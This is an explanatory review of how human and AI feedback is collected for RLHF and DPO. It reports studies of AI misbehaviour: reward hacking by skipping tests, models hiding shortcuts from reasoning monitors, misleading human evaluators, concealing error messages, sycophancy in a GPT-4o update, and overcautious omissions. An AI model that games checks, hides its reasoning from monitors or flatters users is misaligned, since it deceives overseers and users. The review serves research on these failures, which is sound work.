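In Christiano's test of the two schedules, a program gave the labels instead of a person. It looked up the true reward for both clips and always preferred the one with the higher reward, so the offline version's failure came entirely from which clips got labels. The paper's conclusion that human feedback should be interwoven with training rests on this test. The conclusion is well supported as a point about coverage, but the test could not measure whether human teachers become stricter or more bored as the player improves, because the program always applied the game's own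 scoring rule.

Ziegler and colleagues compared offline and online data collection, with paid people labelling the data for both. Labellers judged only text from the original language model in the offline version, but also judged text from the learner as it changed in the online version. For each label, they chose the best of four texts, and each summariser used 60,000 labels. Labellers then compared the two finished models' summaries of 1,024 Reddit posts. They preferred the online model 71% of the time according to the paper's introduction, but 64% according to its table of human judgements. For news articles, the figure was 65%.

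On two style tasks, collecting labels online rather than offline made almost no difference. After 5,000 labels, the two versions tied 50–50 at continuing a story cheerfully, and the online version won 52% to 48% at continuing it with vivid description. These tasks needed very little data, and 20,000 offline labels worked barely better than 5,000. A reward model can probably learn what cheerful writing looks like from the original model's text, but a summariser that changes its whole approach makes errors that the original never made.

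The online model's advantage for summaries is less certain than the percentages suggest, because each model came from a single training run and runs varied a lot. In the same set of judgements on Reddit posts, a model trained on 30,000 labels beat one trained on 60,000 by 60% to 40%. That gap is nearly as large as the online model's advantage, even though more labels would be expected to help. The researchers also say that the online model's lead on an automatic measure of news summaries could be largely noise.

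Any real advantage of online collection would have two possible explanations. The online labellers judged more relevant summaries, and they may also have judged differently after seeing the learner improve. Online collection also made quality control harder. By the time the labelling company identified a careless worker, some of that worker's labels might already have trained the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues therefore recommended collecting labels in batches and checking each batch before using it.

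### Mixing the learner's own answers with others

Much recent work skips the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the learner on pairs of answers in which a judge preferred y₁ to y₂. For each pair it reduces

loss = −log σ( β log[π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x)] − β log[π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x)] )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), π₀ is the policy before training and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. Training makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to where the learner started. In its basic form the learner writes nothing new during training, so the source of the pairs matters even more than in RLHF. Studies of DPO usually call answers on-policy if the learner wrote them before training, or before the current round.

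Four studies from 2025 and 2026 compared sources of answers for training, and AI models gave the labels in the comparisons described here. Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, found that the better source depends on the task. They trained two models with 8 billion parameters and had a reward model choose the better answer in each pair. For one of the two, training on its own answers led to win rates about 6 points higher on maths and 7 points higher on coding than training on other models' answers. Other models' answers led by about 3 points on creative writing and on personal recommendations.

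Training on an equal mix of the learner's own answers and other models' answers did best overall. The weaker learner's win rate against a fixed opponent was 14.2% after training on other models' answers, 15.2% after training on its own and 20.6% after training on the mix. For the stronger learner, the rates were 27.9%, 27.3% and 29.4%, in the same order. The mix may have helped by adding variety, since a model's own answers to a question often begin the same way, while answers from a pool of models differ more.

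*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result with one of the same learners. Another language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, scored every answer from 0 to 9. The researchers kept the spread of score gaps the same and varied only how many of the learner's own answers went into the pairs. Pairing each of the learner's answers with one from another model beat using only other models' answers by 1.38 points on average, and beat using only the learner's own answers, the worst of the three options, by 2.56.

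How the sources are paired matters as much as the proportions. He and colleagues tried two more data sets that also drew half their answers from each source. In one, the preferred answer always came from the learner and the rejected one from another model, and the average score over three tests fell from 29.4 to 23.4. In the other, they reversed the roles, and the score fell to 15.9. When the source predicts which answer was preferred, the learner can reduce the loss by learning superficial features of each source instead of what makes an answer good. In the reversed version, training also lowers the probability of everything that resembles the learner's own writing.

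A human project could create the same shortcut by accident. If experts write polished answers and labellers always prefer them to the learner's attempts, the data has the same form as the reversed version. Including some pairs where the learner's answer wins, and some where both answers come from the same source, would make the shortcut less useful.

The best source can also change during training. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025), three models trained for two rounds on either kind of data, with labels from PairRM, a small preference model. The table shows the percentage-point change in win rate from each round. The second-round figures are for models trained on other models' answers in the first round.

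| Learner | Round | Other models' answers | Learner's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | First | +3.1 | +9.5 |
| Llama-3 | Second | +0.1 | +12.8 |
| Zephyr | First | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| Zephyr | Second | +3.0 | +12.5 |
| Phi-2 | First | +0.2 | −1.6 |
| Phi-2 | Second | +0.5 | −1.1 |

In the first round, Llama-3 gained about three times as much from its own answers as from other models' answers, while Zephyr gained less than half as much from its own as from the others. After one round on other models' answers, Zephyr also gained more from its own. Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages. A learner needs varied examples until it has learned the judge's preferences, and after that it needs good ones.

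They checked this by training Zephyr on Llama-3's answers, which were better than those in the usual pool but less varied. Llama-3's answers raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points when used in the first round and by 8.6 points when used in the second. This pattern resembles the one for Zephyr's own answers, even though Llama-3's answers were off-policy. Quality and variety may therefore explain part of the apparent advantage of on-policy data, though Zephyr's own answers still did better in the second round.

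Sun and colleagues also propose a test for choosing the source. The judge compares the learner's answers with other models' answers to the same prompts, and the developer trains on whichever set wins more often. This test picked the better source in eight of the nine comparisons with these three models. It failed for Zephyr after a first round of training on its own answers, when the test again picked Zephyr's answers but training on other models' answers worked better. A team with human labellers could run the same test on a few hundred prompts before paying for a full data set.

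Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CROCO*, give the strongest case for training on the learner's own answers, though their evidence has gaps. They trained each of two models on its own answers in several European languages, with a reward model judging them. The larger model, EuroLLM-9B, improved in 10 of 14 settings. When they trained it on the smaller model's answers instead, the gains were mostly close to zero. They conclude that the gap comes from the source of the answers, not their quality. But the smaller model had scored lower than EuroLLM-9B in all seven main languages before training, so its answers may have been worse. In Danish, the smaller model's answers led to a larger gain in the multilingual setting than EuroLLM-9B's own answers did (1.7 points against 1.1).

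Zhang and colleagues also had EuroLLM-9B write new answers throughout training, scored by the same reward model, but this fresher data did not help further. On Danish tasks, the model's score stayed within 0.2 points of where it started, while training on a fixed set of its original answers raised it by about 0.6. They suspect the learner adapted to the reward model's quirks. The online version had only 16 answers per prompt to choose from, compared with 64 for the fixed set, and they call the result suggestive.

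Zephyr and Phi-2 at first learned more from judgements on behaviour they never produced, and mixed data beat the learner's own data alone in both studies that tried it. These results weaken the usual argument that judgements on behaviour the learner never produces are largely wasted. The argument is stronger for a learner that already writes better answers than the available alternatives. All the learners in these studies had 9 billion parameters or fewer, so the best mixture for a leading model could be quite different.

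### Separating better cases from changed judgements

In Casper and colleagues' notation, the four DPO studies vary s, the process that picks the examples, and hold f, the judgement of a given example, fixed. This makes them cleaner tests of which examples deserve labels, but it leaves out any change in a person's standards. Following Zephyr from one round to the next might have helped or hurt human judges more than its new answers helped or hurt PairRM.

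Christiano and colleagues compared people with a fixed scoring rule, using online data for both. On most Atari games, human labels worked about as well as 40% fewer labels from the scoring rule. One cause they suggested was that contractors worked at uneven rates, so their labels were concentrated in narrow parts of the game. That would be an effect of which cases were labeled, even though people caused it.

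In the driving game Enduro, the learner rarely passed another car by chance, so the game's score taught it little. Human labellers rewarded any progress towards passing, and the learner trained on their judgements did better than one trained on the score. This may be what MacGlashan's team would call praise for improvement, or the labellers may simply have understood that getting close is useful. The human result for each task came from one training run, and nobody checked whether labellers rewarded partial progress less once the learner could pass.

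An experiment with people could separate the two effects by adding a second group of labellers to a design like Ziegler's. One group would follow the learner from its first version to its last, while the other would see only the last version's summaries, mixed with summaries from other sources and without any history. Both groups would compare the same pairs, and the researchers would train one reward model on each group's choices. Any reliable difference between the resulting learners would come from what the first group had seen before. To measure the value of fresh cases, a third group, also without any history, would judge the same number of pairs from the first version. Each condition would need several training runs because runs vary so much.

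## Correcting the errors that show

Fresh samples show a teacher the learner's current mistakes, but she can correct only the ones she notices. An error is visible if she would notice it with the information and time she has, and hidden otherwise. The same error can be visible to one teacher and hidden from another. If an assistant summarizing a council meeting reports that a motion passed when it failed, a reviewer with the minutes open can catch the error, but one who reads only the summary can't.

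This raises a worry about any training that relies on corrections. The argument has four premises:

1. Teachers correct the errors they notice.
2. Training makes the corrected behaviour rarer.
3. Hidden errors attract no corrections, so training does not reduce them in the same way.
4. Some corrected behaviour doesn't stop, but changes into a form that the teacher does not notice.

If premises 1 to 3 hold, the error rate that the teacher observes falls faster than the true one. Premise 4 widens the gap.

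### How the gap grows

Suppose the assistant makes 20 visible and 10 hidden errors per 100 tasks, and each round of training halves the visible ones. The table shows what happens if the hidden errors stay at 10, and what happens if a fifth of the visible errors that disappear in each round become hidden.

| Round | Visible | Hidden, if unchanged | Total | Hidden, if a fifth convert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
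| Start | 20 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 12 | 22 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 13 | 18 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 10 | 12.5 | 13.5 | 16 |

The reviewer sees errors fall by 87.5%. Total errors fall by 58% if the number of hidden errors stays the same, and by 47% if some visible errors become hidden. Hidden errors were a third of the total at the start and are at least 80% of it by the end.

The assistant has still improved in both versions. The total number of errors can rise only if more than one hidden error is added for each visible error that disappears. But if the people who use the summaries catch and fix the visible errors, only the hidden ones do harm, and in the second version those have risen from 10 to 13.5.

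The reviewer's habits can add to the problem. After she stopped checking figures in April, any wrong figure that she would have caught in January became a hidden error, even though the assistant had not changed.

### What a teacher infers from what she can't see

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF rewards when the evaluator sees only part of what happened. Their evaluator forms a belief about the rest. Let s be everything that happened, O(s) the part she sees, G(s) the true value of s, and B(s′ | O(s)) the probability she gives to each possible course of events s′. The value she assigns is

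G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′)

where the sum runs over every s′. Standard RLHF treats her choices as if they reflected G, so it trains the learner towards whatever has the highest G_obs, which is whatever looks best.

In one example, an assistant installs software and the evaluator reads the log. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages. If a program called CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the evaluator can't tell whether its installation failed with the error hidden or the assistant never tried to install it.

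An example with invented values shows how this can reward concealment. Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 to the user if the error message is visible and −7 if it is hidden, because then nobody can tell what went wrong. Not trying is worth 0. If the evaluator thinks there is a probability p that a silent log conceals a failure, she values the log at −7p, so she prefers it to the visible error message whenever p is below 5/7, or about 71%.

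In this case, training favours the hidden error over the visible one, which is worse than the third premise's assumption that the hidden error only escapes correction.

A suspicious evaluator causes a different problem. In the second example, the assistant installs a package called NumPy, and a successful installation normally produces no message. The assistant can turn on a detailed log, which proves that it did the work but clutters the output. If the evaluator is suspicious when no message appears, they reward the assistant for including the log. But an evaluator who assumes the installation succeeded will rate a skipped one just as highly, and the assistant learns to skip it.

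Lang and colleagues call these two failures overjustification and deceptive inflation. In overjustification, the learner gives up real value so that the evaluator underestimates it less. In deceptive inflation, the learner looks better by making her overestimate it more. They prove that if what she sees depends only on what happened, with no random noise, a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these failures compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best.

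The proof assumes that the evaluator's belief stays fixed while the learner trains, but a real teacher's belief changes as she watches. After months of successful installations, she is likely to read silence as success, and the assistant then learns to skip the work. Watching can also help. Lang and colleagues show that the gap between appearance and truth disappears if the evaluator knows the learner's exact policy and reasons perfectly, because she can then work out how often silence means failure. They call this case unrealistic, and a teacher who relies on her memory of an older version of the learner may be confident but wrong.

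### People judging answers after training

The software examples used simulated evaluators, but Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used human ones in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, small by present standards, on reading questions and programming problems. People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. The 35 people judging reading answers had the passage and three minutes per question. The 10 students judging programs could run the code and had ten minutes per program.

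Training hardly changed how often the answers were correct, but it made people accept them more often. The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong answers that people accepted, measured on problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
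| Reading, reward model trained on general chatbot comparisons | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, passing two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The programming result comes closest to showing visible errors turning into hidden ones. A pilot study had found that people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark. After training, its wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote. They also contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list, and they were harder to follow. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program, but only the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried. Evaluators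 spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so they had not become careless.

During this training, the reward came from a program or a reward model. People gave no feedback and judged only the results. The experiment shows that training against a shallow check can produce errors that people miss when they check in a similar way. It does not show what happens when those people correct the model over repeated rounds.

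Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report more serious problems in the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). The training program cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage at all. The learner often couldn't find the right answer and the judge couldn't recognise it, so there was little left to reward except persuasive writing.

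The researchers reran the setting that used general chatbot comparisons, with a newer model, full passages and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% over training. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages short again and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or the programming experiment. In the programming experiment, about a third of the problem descriptions had been cut short, and a tight limit on answer length may have encouraged dense code.

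The reading result is therefore poor evidence about how often ordinary RLHF misleads people. It is better evidence about judges who can't see what they are judging, and in that way it fits Lang's model. The people in Wen's study, however, did have the passages and still accepted more wrong answers after training. This problem weakens the programming result less, but the limit on length could also explain the unreadable code.

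People can also miss changes to their own judgements. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly reversed people's stated preferences between two texts, and 91% of the reversals went unnoticed. In a separate test of reward models, between a sixth and a third of the labels had to be wrong before the reward signal halved, while the standard accuracy measure hardly changed. A developer who relies on that measure could miss a lot of bad feedback.

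### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, made it much more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes replies that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

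The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Unlike the penalties in laboratory studies, these ratings came from people using the product. A user who gets an agreeable reply may see nothing wrong with it, but the fault is much easier to see across thousands of conversations in which the model agrees with everyone.

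OpenAI's checks before release had the same gap, since none of the required evaluations measured sycophancy. The automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results were positive.

The first premise is therefore too simple. Noticing an error leads to a correction only if somebody acts on it, and people can easily overrule a vague unease when the numbers look good. The case also counts against the most pessimistic version of the argument, because testing missed the fault but heavy use exposed it within days. However, sycophancy was easy to notice at that scale, and a fault that gave users plausible but false figures might have taken much longer to find.

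### Automated penalties and unspoken shortcuts

The clearest evidence that a correction can hide a behaviour comes from automated feedback. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can reveal that a model is about to take a shortcut, such as making a test pass without doing the work. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used GPT-4o to check for such shortcuts while OpenAI trained a more advanced model to write code.

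The model had found two tricks that worked almost everywhere: ending the program before all the tests had run, and raising an exception that skipped them. Seeing the model's reasoning as well as its actions and outputs raised the share of these that the monitor caught from 60% to 95%.

Once the researchers closed the loopholes, the shortcuts quickly became rare. Closing a loophole removes the reward for every use of it, including uses that nobody noticed, whereas a penalty applies only to detected shortcuts. Baker and colleagues still worried that closing only the loopholes they could find might push the model towards others that the monitor would miss. They had found no evidence of this, so this part of the selection argument was still a conjecture in their setting.

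They then trained a less advanced model, using the monitor's verdict as a penalty. Early in training, this model was more capable than one trained without the penalty and took no more shortcuts. Later, it stopped mentioning its intentions but kept taking shortcuts.

Google had a similar result by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning, and give it as a reason not to penalise what a model writes there. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and was not part of any released model. During training, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%.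 The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

For a rough estimate from these figures, suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and the number rose to 126, in line with the signs in its solutions. The shortcuts it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, and those it mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80. Someone who judged progress by the 61% fall in telltale words would have thought the problem was mostly solved, although even the mentioned shortcuts would have fallen by only about 10%.

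In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty reduced these mentions. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the rise in shortcuts, which the tasks themselves may have rewarded. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help separate these two possible causes.

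A human teacher might produce the same effect, but these results don't show that. An automated penalty responds to the same signs in every practice attempt, so the learner has many chances to find behavior that avoids it. A person gives far fewer corrections and may change what she looks for once she suspects that something is missing.

Automation can also introduce faults that people would have rejected. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that features such as length, structure and jargon had an average correlation of +0.36 with the preferences of trained reward models, but −0.12 with people's preferences. A labeller might easily see that an answer is padded, but that helps only if somebody shows her the padded answers that the reward model scores highly.

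### Overcorrection

A teacher can also correct a visible error too strongly. In January, an invented vote alarms the council reviewer, who then marks down anything that might be made up. The assistant learns to leave out votes unless it is almost certain of them, and by April its summaries omit real votes.

Suppose the assistant thinks there is a probability p that a vote took place. Let w₁ be the penalty for including a false vote and w₂ the penalty for omitting a real one. Including the vote has an expected penalty of (1 − p)w₁, and omitting it has an expected penalty of p·w₂. An assistant that minimises its penalty therefore includes the vote only if

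p > w₁ / (w₁ + w₂)

If the reviewer penalises inventions and omissions equally, the threshold is 50%. If she is so worried about inventions that she penalises them nine times as heavily, it rises to 90%. Given 100 possible votes that are each 80% likely to be real, the assistant would then omit them all, leaving out about 80 real votes to avoid about 20 false ones.

A nine-to-one ratio may be right if a false vote would do great damage. It is overcorrection if the ratio comes from last week's embarrassment and the reviewer would reject it on reflection. The new errors are also harder to see. A councillor reading the summary may recognise an invented vote as false, but an omission shows up only when someone compares the summary with the minutes. So overcorrection can replace visible errors with hidden ones even if the learner never finds a way around a penalty. If someone then complains about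 a missing vote, the reviewer may start rewarding completeness at the expense of accuracy.

There is little evidence of this whole cycle in human teachers. The experiments with the virtual dog and with Atari games found that recent bad performance changes people's ratings, but they did not test whether the learner then developed the opposite fault. In Lang's mathematical model, a suspicious evaluator's distrust of silence produces needless detail, which comes close to the full cycle but is not evidence about human teachers.

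The risk still affects how developers should respond to a visible failure. In its first account of the GPT-4o update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it planned to steer the model explicitly away from sycophancy. Too much steering could produce a model that contradicts people for no reason. OpenAI did not report that this happened, and its later plans were broader, including a formal review of hallucination, deception, reliability and personality before each launch.

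The simplest safeguard is to measure both errors together. Google DeepMind's language-model interpretability team uses safety evaluations that measure how often a model gives unsafe answers to harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless requests that look harmful. Measuring both makes it easy to see when a correction reduces one error by increasing the other. The council could likewise count invented and omitted votes on the same sheet.

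### Corrections that reach unseen errors

The third premise fails if visible and hidden errors have a common cause. For example, an assistant may both invent votes and misstate figures because it fills gaps with whatever sounds plausible. Correcting the invented votes could then teach it to rely on the minutes in general, which would make unnoticed false figures rarer too.

In the worked example, suppose each round also removes a quarter of the hidden errors. After three rounds, 4.2 of the original 10 remain. Adding the 2.5 visible errors gives 6.7, about half the total when the hidden errors stay the same. The observed rate still falls faster than the true one, but the gap is much smaller.

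Chandna and colleagues' corrected experiment gives this reply some support. Their reward model had learned from people's general preferences between chatbot answers, and it was never given the correct answers to the reading questions. Training the learner with it still raised accuracy by 23 percentage points once both models had the passage. Rewarding what looks good can reduce real errors when telling the truth is a practical way to look good. Baker's results early in training point the same way. Neither study separated errors a person would have noticed from errors they would have missed, so neither measures how far corrections spread from the first kind to the second.

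Researchers could test directly whether the lessons generalise by dividing a learner's errors by type, correcting only half of the types, and counting errors of every type before and after training. A fall in errors of the uncorrected types would show that the lessons had generalised. The researchers would also need to check carefully for new types of error, in case the corrected errors had changed form.

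How far a correction spreads probably depends on the information it gives the learner. "Check every vote against the minutes" states a rule that covers many cases, whereas a low mark on one summary leaves the learner to guess what was wrong with it. Developers face a similar problem when they defend only against the attacks that red teamers have found.

### Samples, audits and fresh reviewers

Random sampling helps correct for a teacher's habit of looking only where she expects trouble. If the council draws 50 summaries at random each month, the sample will include summaries of the routine meetings that the reviewer stopped reading. But a small sample can easily miss rare errors. If 10% of summaries contain a certain fault, the chance that a sample of 50 includes none of them is about 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰). If only 1% contain it, the chance is about 60%, and the council would need roughly 300 summaries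 to have a 95% chance of including at least one with the fault.

A random sample can include faulty summaries, but a reviewer who skims it will miss the same subtle errors as before, so she needs to check at least part of it more thoroughly. Lang and colleagues suggest combining quick judgements based on partial information with more laborious ones based on full information. The reviewer might skim 200 summaries and compare 20 of them with the minutes line by line. The difference between the two error rates would show roughly how much her skimming misses.

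The council could also estimate how many genuine errors a batch contains by planting false ones. If it adds 20 false figures and the reviewer finds 8, she is catching about 40%. If she also finds 6 genuine errors, the batch probably contained about 15 genuine errors in total. This estimate will be too low if the genuine errors are harder to spot than the planted ones, which is likely if the assistant has already been trained on her corrections.

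AI judges can cover far more cases than a human reviewer, but they also make mistakes. Google DeepMind's team ran automated raters over 50,000 randomly chosen, anonymised user prompts to look for several kinds of bad behaviour, and warned that many of the flagged cases were probably false alarms. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 answers would appear about 50 times in a set that size, while a judge that wrongly flags 1% of good answers would raise about 500 false alarms. People would have to check the flagged cases and some of the unflagged ones, since the judge may miss the same errors that people do.

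A fixed audit set, a set of tasks with known answers that the developer keeps out of training, makes it easier to compare one round with the next because the answers stay the same even if the reviewer becomes stricter or more trusting. Wen and colleagues could detect the growing gap between approval and correctness only because they had such answers. For the programming tasks, they checked correctness with an average of 34 tests per problem, far more than their evaluators wrote. But a fixed set finds only the kinds of error that its designers thought to include. OpenAI's many evaluations before the GPT-4o update missed sycophancy because none of those required for release tested for it. Random samples from current use can reveal new faults, and the developer can then add tests for them to the fixed set.

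Giving reviewers more information addresses hidden errors more directly. Baker's monitor improved greatly when it could read the model's reasoning, and Chandna's learner did much better when its judge could see the passage. But as Google's accident shows, written reasoning is useful to a reviewer only as long as training has not taught the model to leave things out of it.

Developers can also change the training method to account for what the evaluator can't see. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where standard RLHF had failed. The changed method found the best policy in three of them, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the assistant kept hiding its error messages because the evaluator's choices were not enough to determine what she wanted. The method also requires the developer to know what the evaluator believes about the parts she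 can't see, which is hard to find out from a real person.

Reviewers who have not seen the learner's recent failures should be less prone to overcorrection, because last week's invented vote can't influence their marks. The experiments on contrast effects make this plausible, though none of them tested it as a remedy. But reviewers who have never seen the assistant invent a vote may not think to check for one, and may take a missing vote to mean that none took place. The council could have an experienced reviewer list the things to check and a newcomer do the marking. The newcomer would have the minutes open and would not be told how the assistant did last month.

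## Repeated rounds of RLHF

Training pushes the learner towards whatever its reward model scores highly, including unfamiliar answers that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore ask human raters to judge the updated learner's answers, and use those judgements to train a new reward model before they train the learner again.

### Weekly updates at Anthropic

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested how far a learner can be trained against a reward model before the model's scores become unreliable. They split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained the learner against one reward model and scored its answers with the other. The two models' scores agreed until the learner had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model used in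 training gave higher scores than the other, so part of the learner's apparent progress came from that model's quirks. The team attributed this to having too few human judgements of high-scoring answers.

To get more of those judgements, they repeated a cycle:

1. They trained the best policy they could with the current reward model.
2. Crowdworkers chatted with it and chose the better of two replies at each turn.
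3. The team added these comparisons to the earlier ones and trained a new reward model on the whole collection.
4. They trained a new policy against the new reward model and went back to step 2.

The project first collected 44,000 comparisons of the helpfulness of replies from an initial model with 52 billion parameters. Another 52,000 used the same model, but it typically generated 16 replies and an early reward model was used to pick the best. The last 22,000 came from a series of RLHF models that the team updated roughly once a week for about five weeks. RLHF tends to make a model's replies more alike, so the team kept several versions in use at once to preserve some variety.

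The final reward model predicted the crowdworkers' choices 74% of the time on the initial model's replies, 70% on the filtered replies and 67% on replies from the RLHF models. Better replies were harder to tell apart, even though the reward model had trained on all three kinds.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the models from the weekly cycle to earlier ones, but those models had also been trained on more data and with better settings. The team therefore trained two more policies with identical settings and equal amounts of data, one on comparisons from the initial model only and the other on an even mixture of all three kinds of comparisons. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

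This is good evidence that collecting judgements on better answers helps, but weaker evidence that the weekly cycle does, because half of the newer data came from the filtered model. The pool of workers also changed, probably for the better according to Bai and colleagues, so better labels could explain part of the result. Crowdworkers also judged the finished policies, so any shift in their tastes during the project would have favoured the policy trained on recent labels.

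### Five versions of Llama 2

*Llama 2* (2023) describes a larger project of the same kind at Meta. The company collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches and trained five successive RLHF versions of a chat model. Raters wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two versions of the model, and recorded how strongly they preferred their choice. Meta gathered comparisons on the latest models before each new round of tuning.

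Up to the third version, Meta trained each model only on the best answers from the version before. The third version was better overall but worse than earlier versions at some things, such as writing poems that rhyme. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data and reports that this fixed the problem, though it gives no figures.

Over the 14 weeks, raters chose "significantly better" less often and "negligibly better" or "unsure" much more often. Meta's explanation is that the models had improved, so raters were choosing between two good answers. Raters becoming stricter about both answers would not alone produce this pattern, since the gap between the answers would stay the same. But Meta also asked for harder prompts as the project went on and kept adding raters, so the models' improvement may not be the whole explanation.

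Close comparisons are also less useful for training. Meta's helpfulness reward model predicted 80.7% of the choices that raters marked "significantly better", but only 54.7% of those marked "negligibly better" or "unsure", which is little better than guessing. By the last week, Meta was collecting about 45 times as many comparisons as in the first, and more of them were close ones, which the reward model predicted least accurately.

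### Practice in 2025 and 2026

It is not publicly known how much human feedback goes into each round for today's leading models, or how that compares with the amount of AI feedback. The GPT-4o update shows that human signals were still in use in 2025.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta, starting from Llama 3.1, trained 15 versions of a model that plays characters in social chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from choices by trained human annotators. Signals from users, such as a thumbs-up or continuing the conversation, had a smaller role, and AI judges helped to monitor the results. Meta aimed to increase how often and how much people used the model, so this mix of feedback may not be typical of general assistants.

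The team's records show how quickly a reward model can go out of date. In late 2024, the team trained four reward models, each on all the comparisons collected by then, and tested every model on four batches of labels. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted the annotators' choices about recorded conversations. Guessing would score 50%.

| Reward model trained on labels up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
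|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

After about a month, a reward model usually predicted new labels only a little better than chance. When annotators chatted with the character themselves, the September model did no better than chance on two of the three later batches. Training on the new labels restored accuracy on them without reducing accuracy on the old ones.

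Fresh labels did not prevent every failure. A reward measure based on users' conversations scored version 12 higher than its predecessor 70.7% of the time, but one based on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In a week-long test with randomly assigned users, active users' amount of use fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that the model had exploited its reward model, and afterwards treated a win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

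Researchers are also developing ways to use fewer human labels. *RLTHF* (2025) has an AI model label the data first, then directs people to the cases it probably got wrong. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) uses four rounds of training, with no human labels, to produce an AI judge of answers about images. The judge improved by about 10% in the first round and by an average of 3% in each later round. Neither paper shows how common such methods are in commercial training. An AI judge's standards could also change, because a judge retrained each round may score the same answer differently.

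### Overoptimisation over four rounds

A learner overoptimises when its score from the trained reward model keeps rising while the true quality of its answers stalls or falls. Repeated rounds of RLHF might fix this, or the learner might exploit new flaws in each new reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, used a simulation to test both possibilities.

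The researchers used AlpacaFarm, a collection of 52,000 instructions for research on human feedback, and replaced the human raters with a "gold" scoring model of 7 billion parameters. The learner had 410 million parameters and most of the reward models had 70 million. In each of four rounds, the learner wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better one. They trained a reward model on these choices, then trained the learner against it for 6,000 steps. They ran most set-ups eight times with different random seeds and tested the results on 2,000 new instructions.

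They measured how far the learner had moved from its initial policy π₀ by averaging the log ratio from the drift penalty over the learner's own answers:

D = E[ log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ]

D is zero when the two policies are identical. In the first round, the learner's gold score collapsed once D passed about 200 and eventually fell below zero. By the fourth round, learners that restarted from the initial policy kept a positive gold score even at high D, and the gap between the trained reward model's scores and the gold scores had shrunk. But most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. When the researchers compared the full distributions of scores instead of the averages, the trained and gold scores still diverged in every round once D was large enough.

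Wolf and colleagues compared several ways of carrying information from one round to the next:

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which labels train the reward model | Newest round only, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or all labels pooled | Pooling did best; sampling did slightly better than using the newest round |
| What the learner maximises | Newest reward model's score, the average or lowest score from all reward models, or the score of one model made by averaging their parameters | Little difference with small reward models |
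| Where the learner starts | The initial policy, the previous round's policy, or a blend | The initial policy was the most robust |

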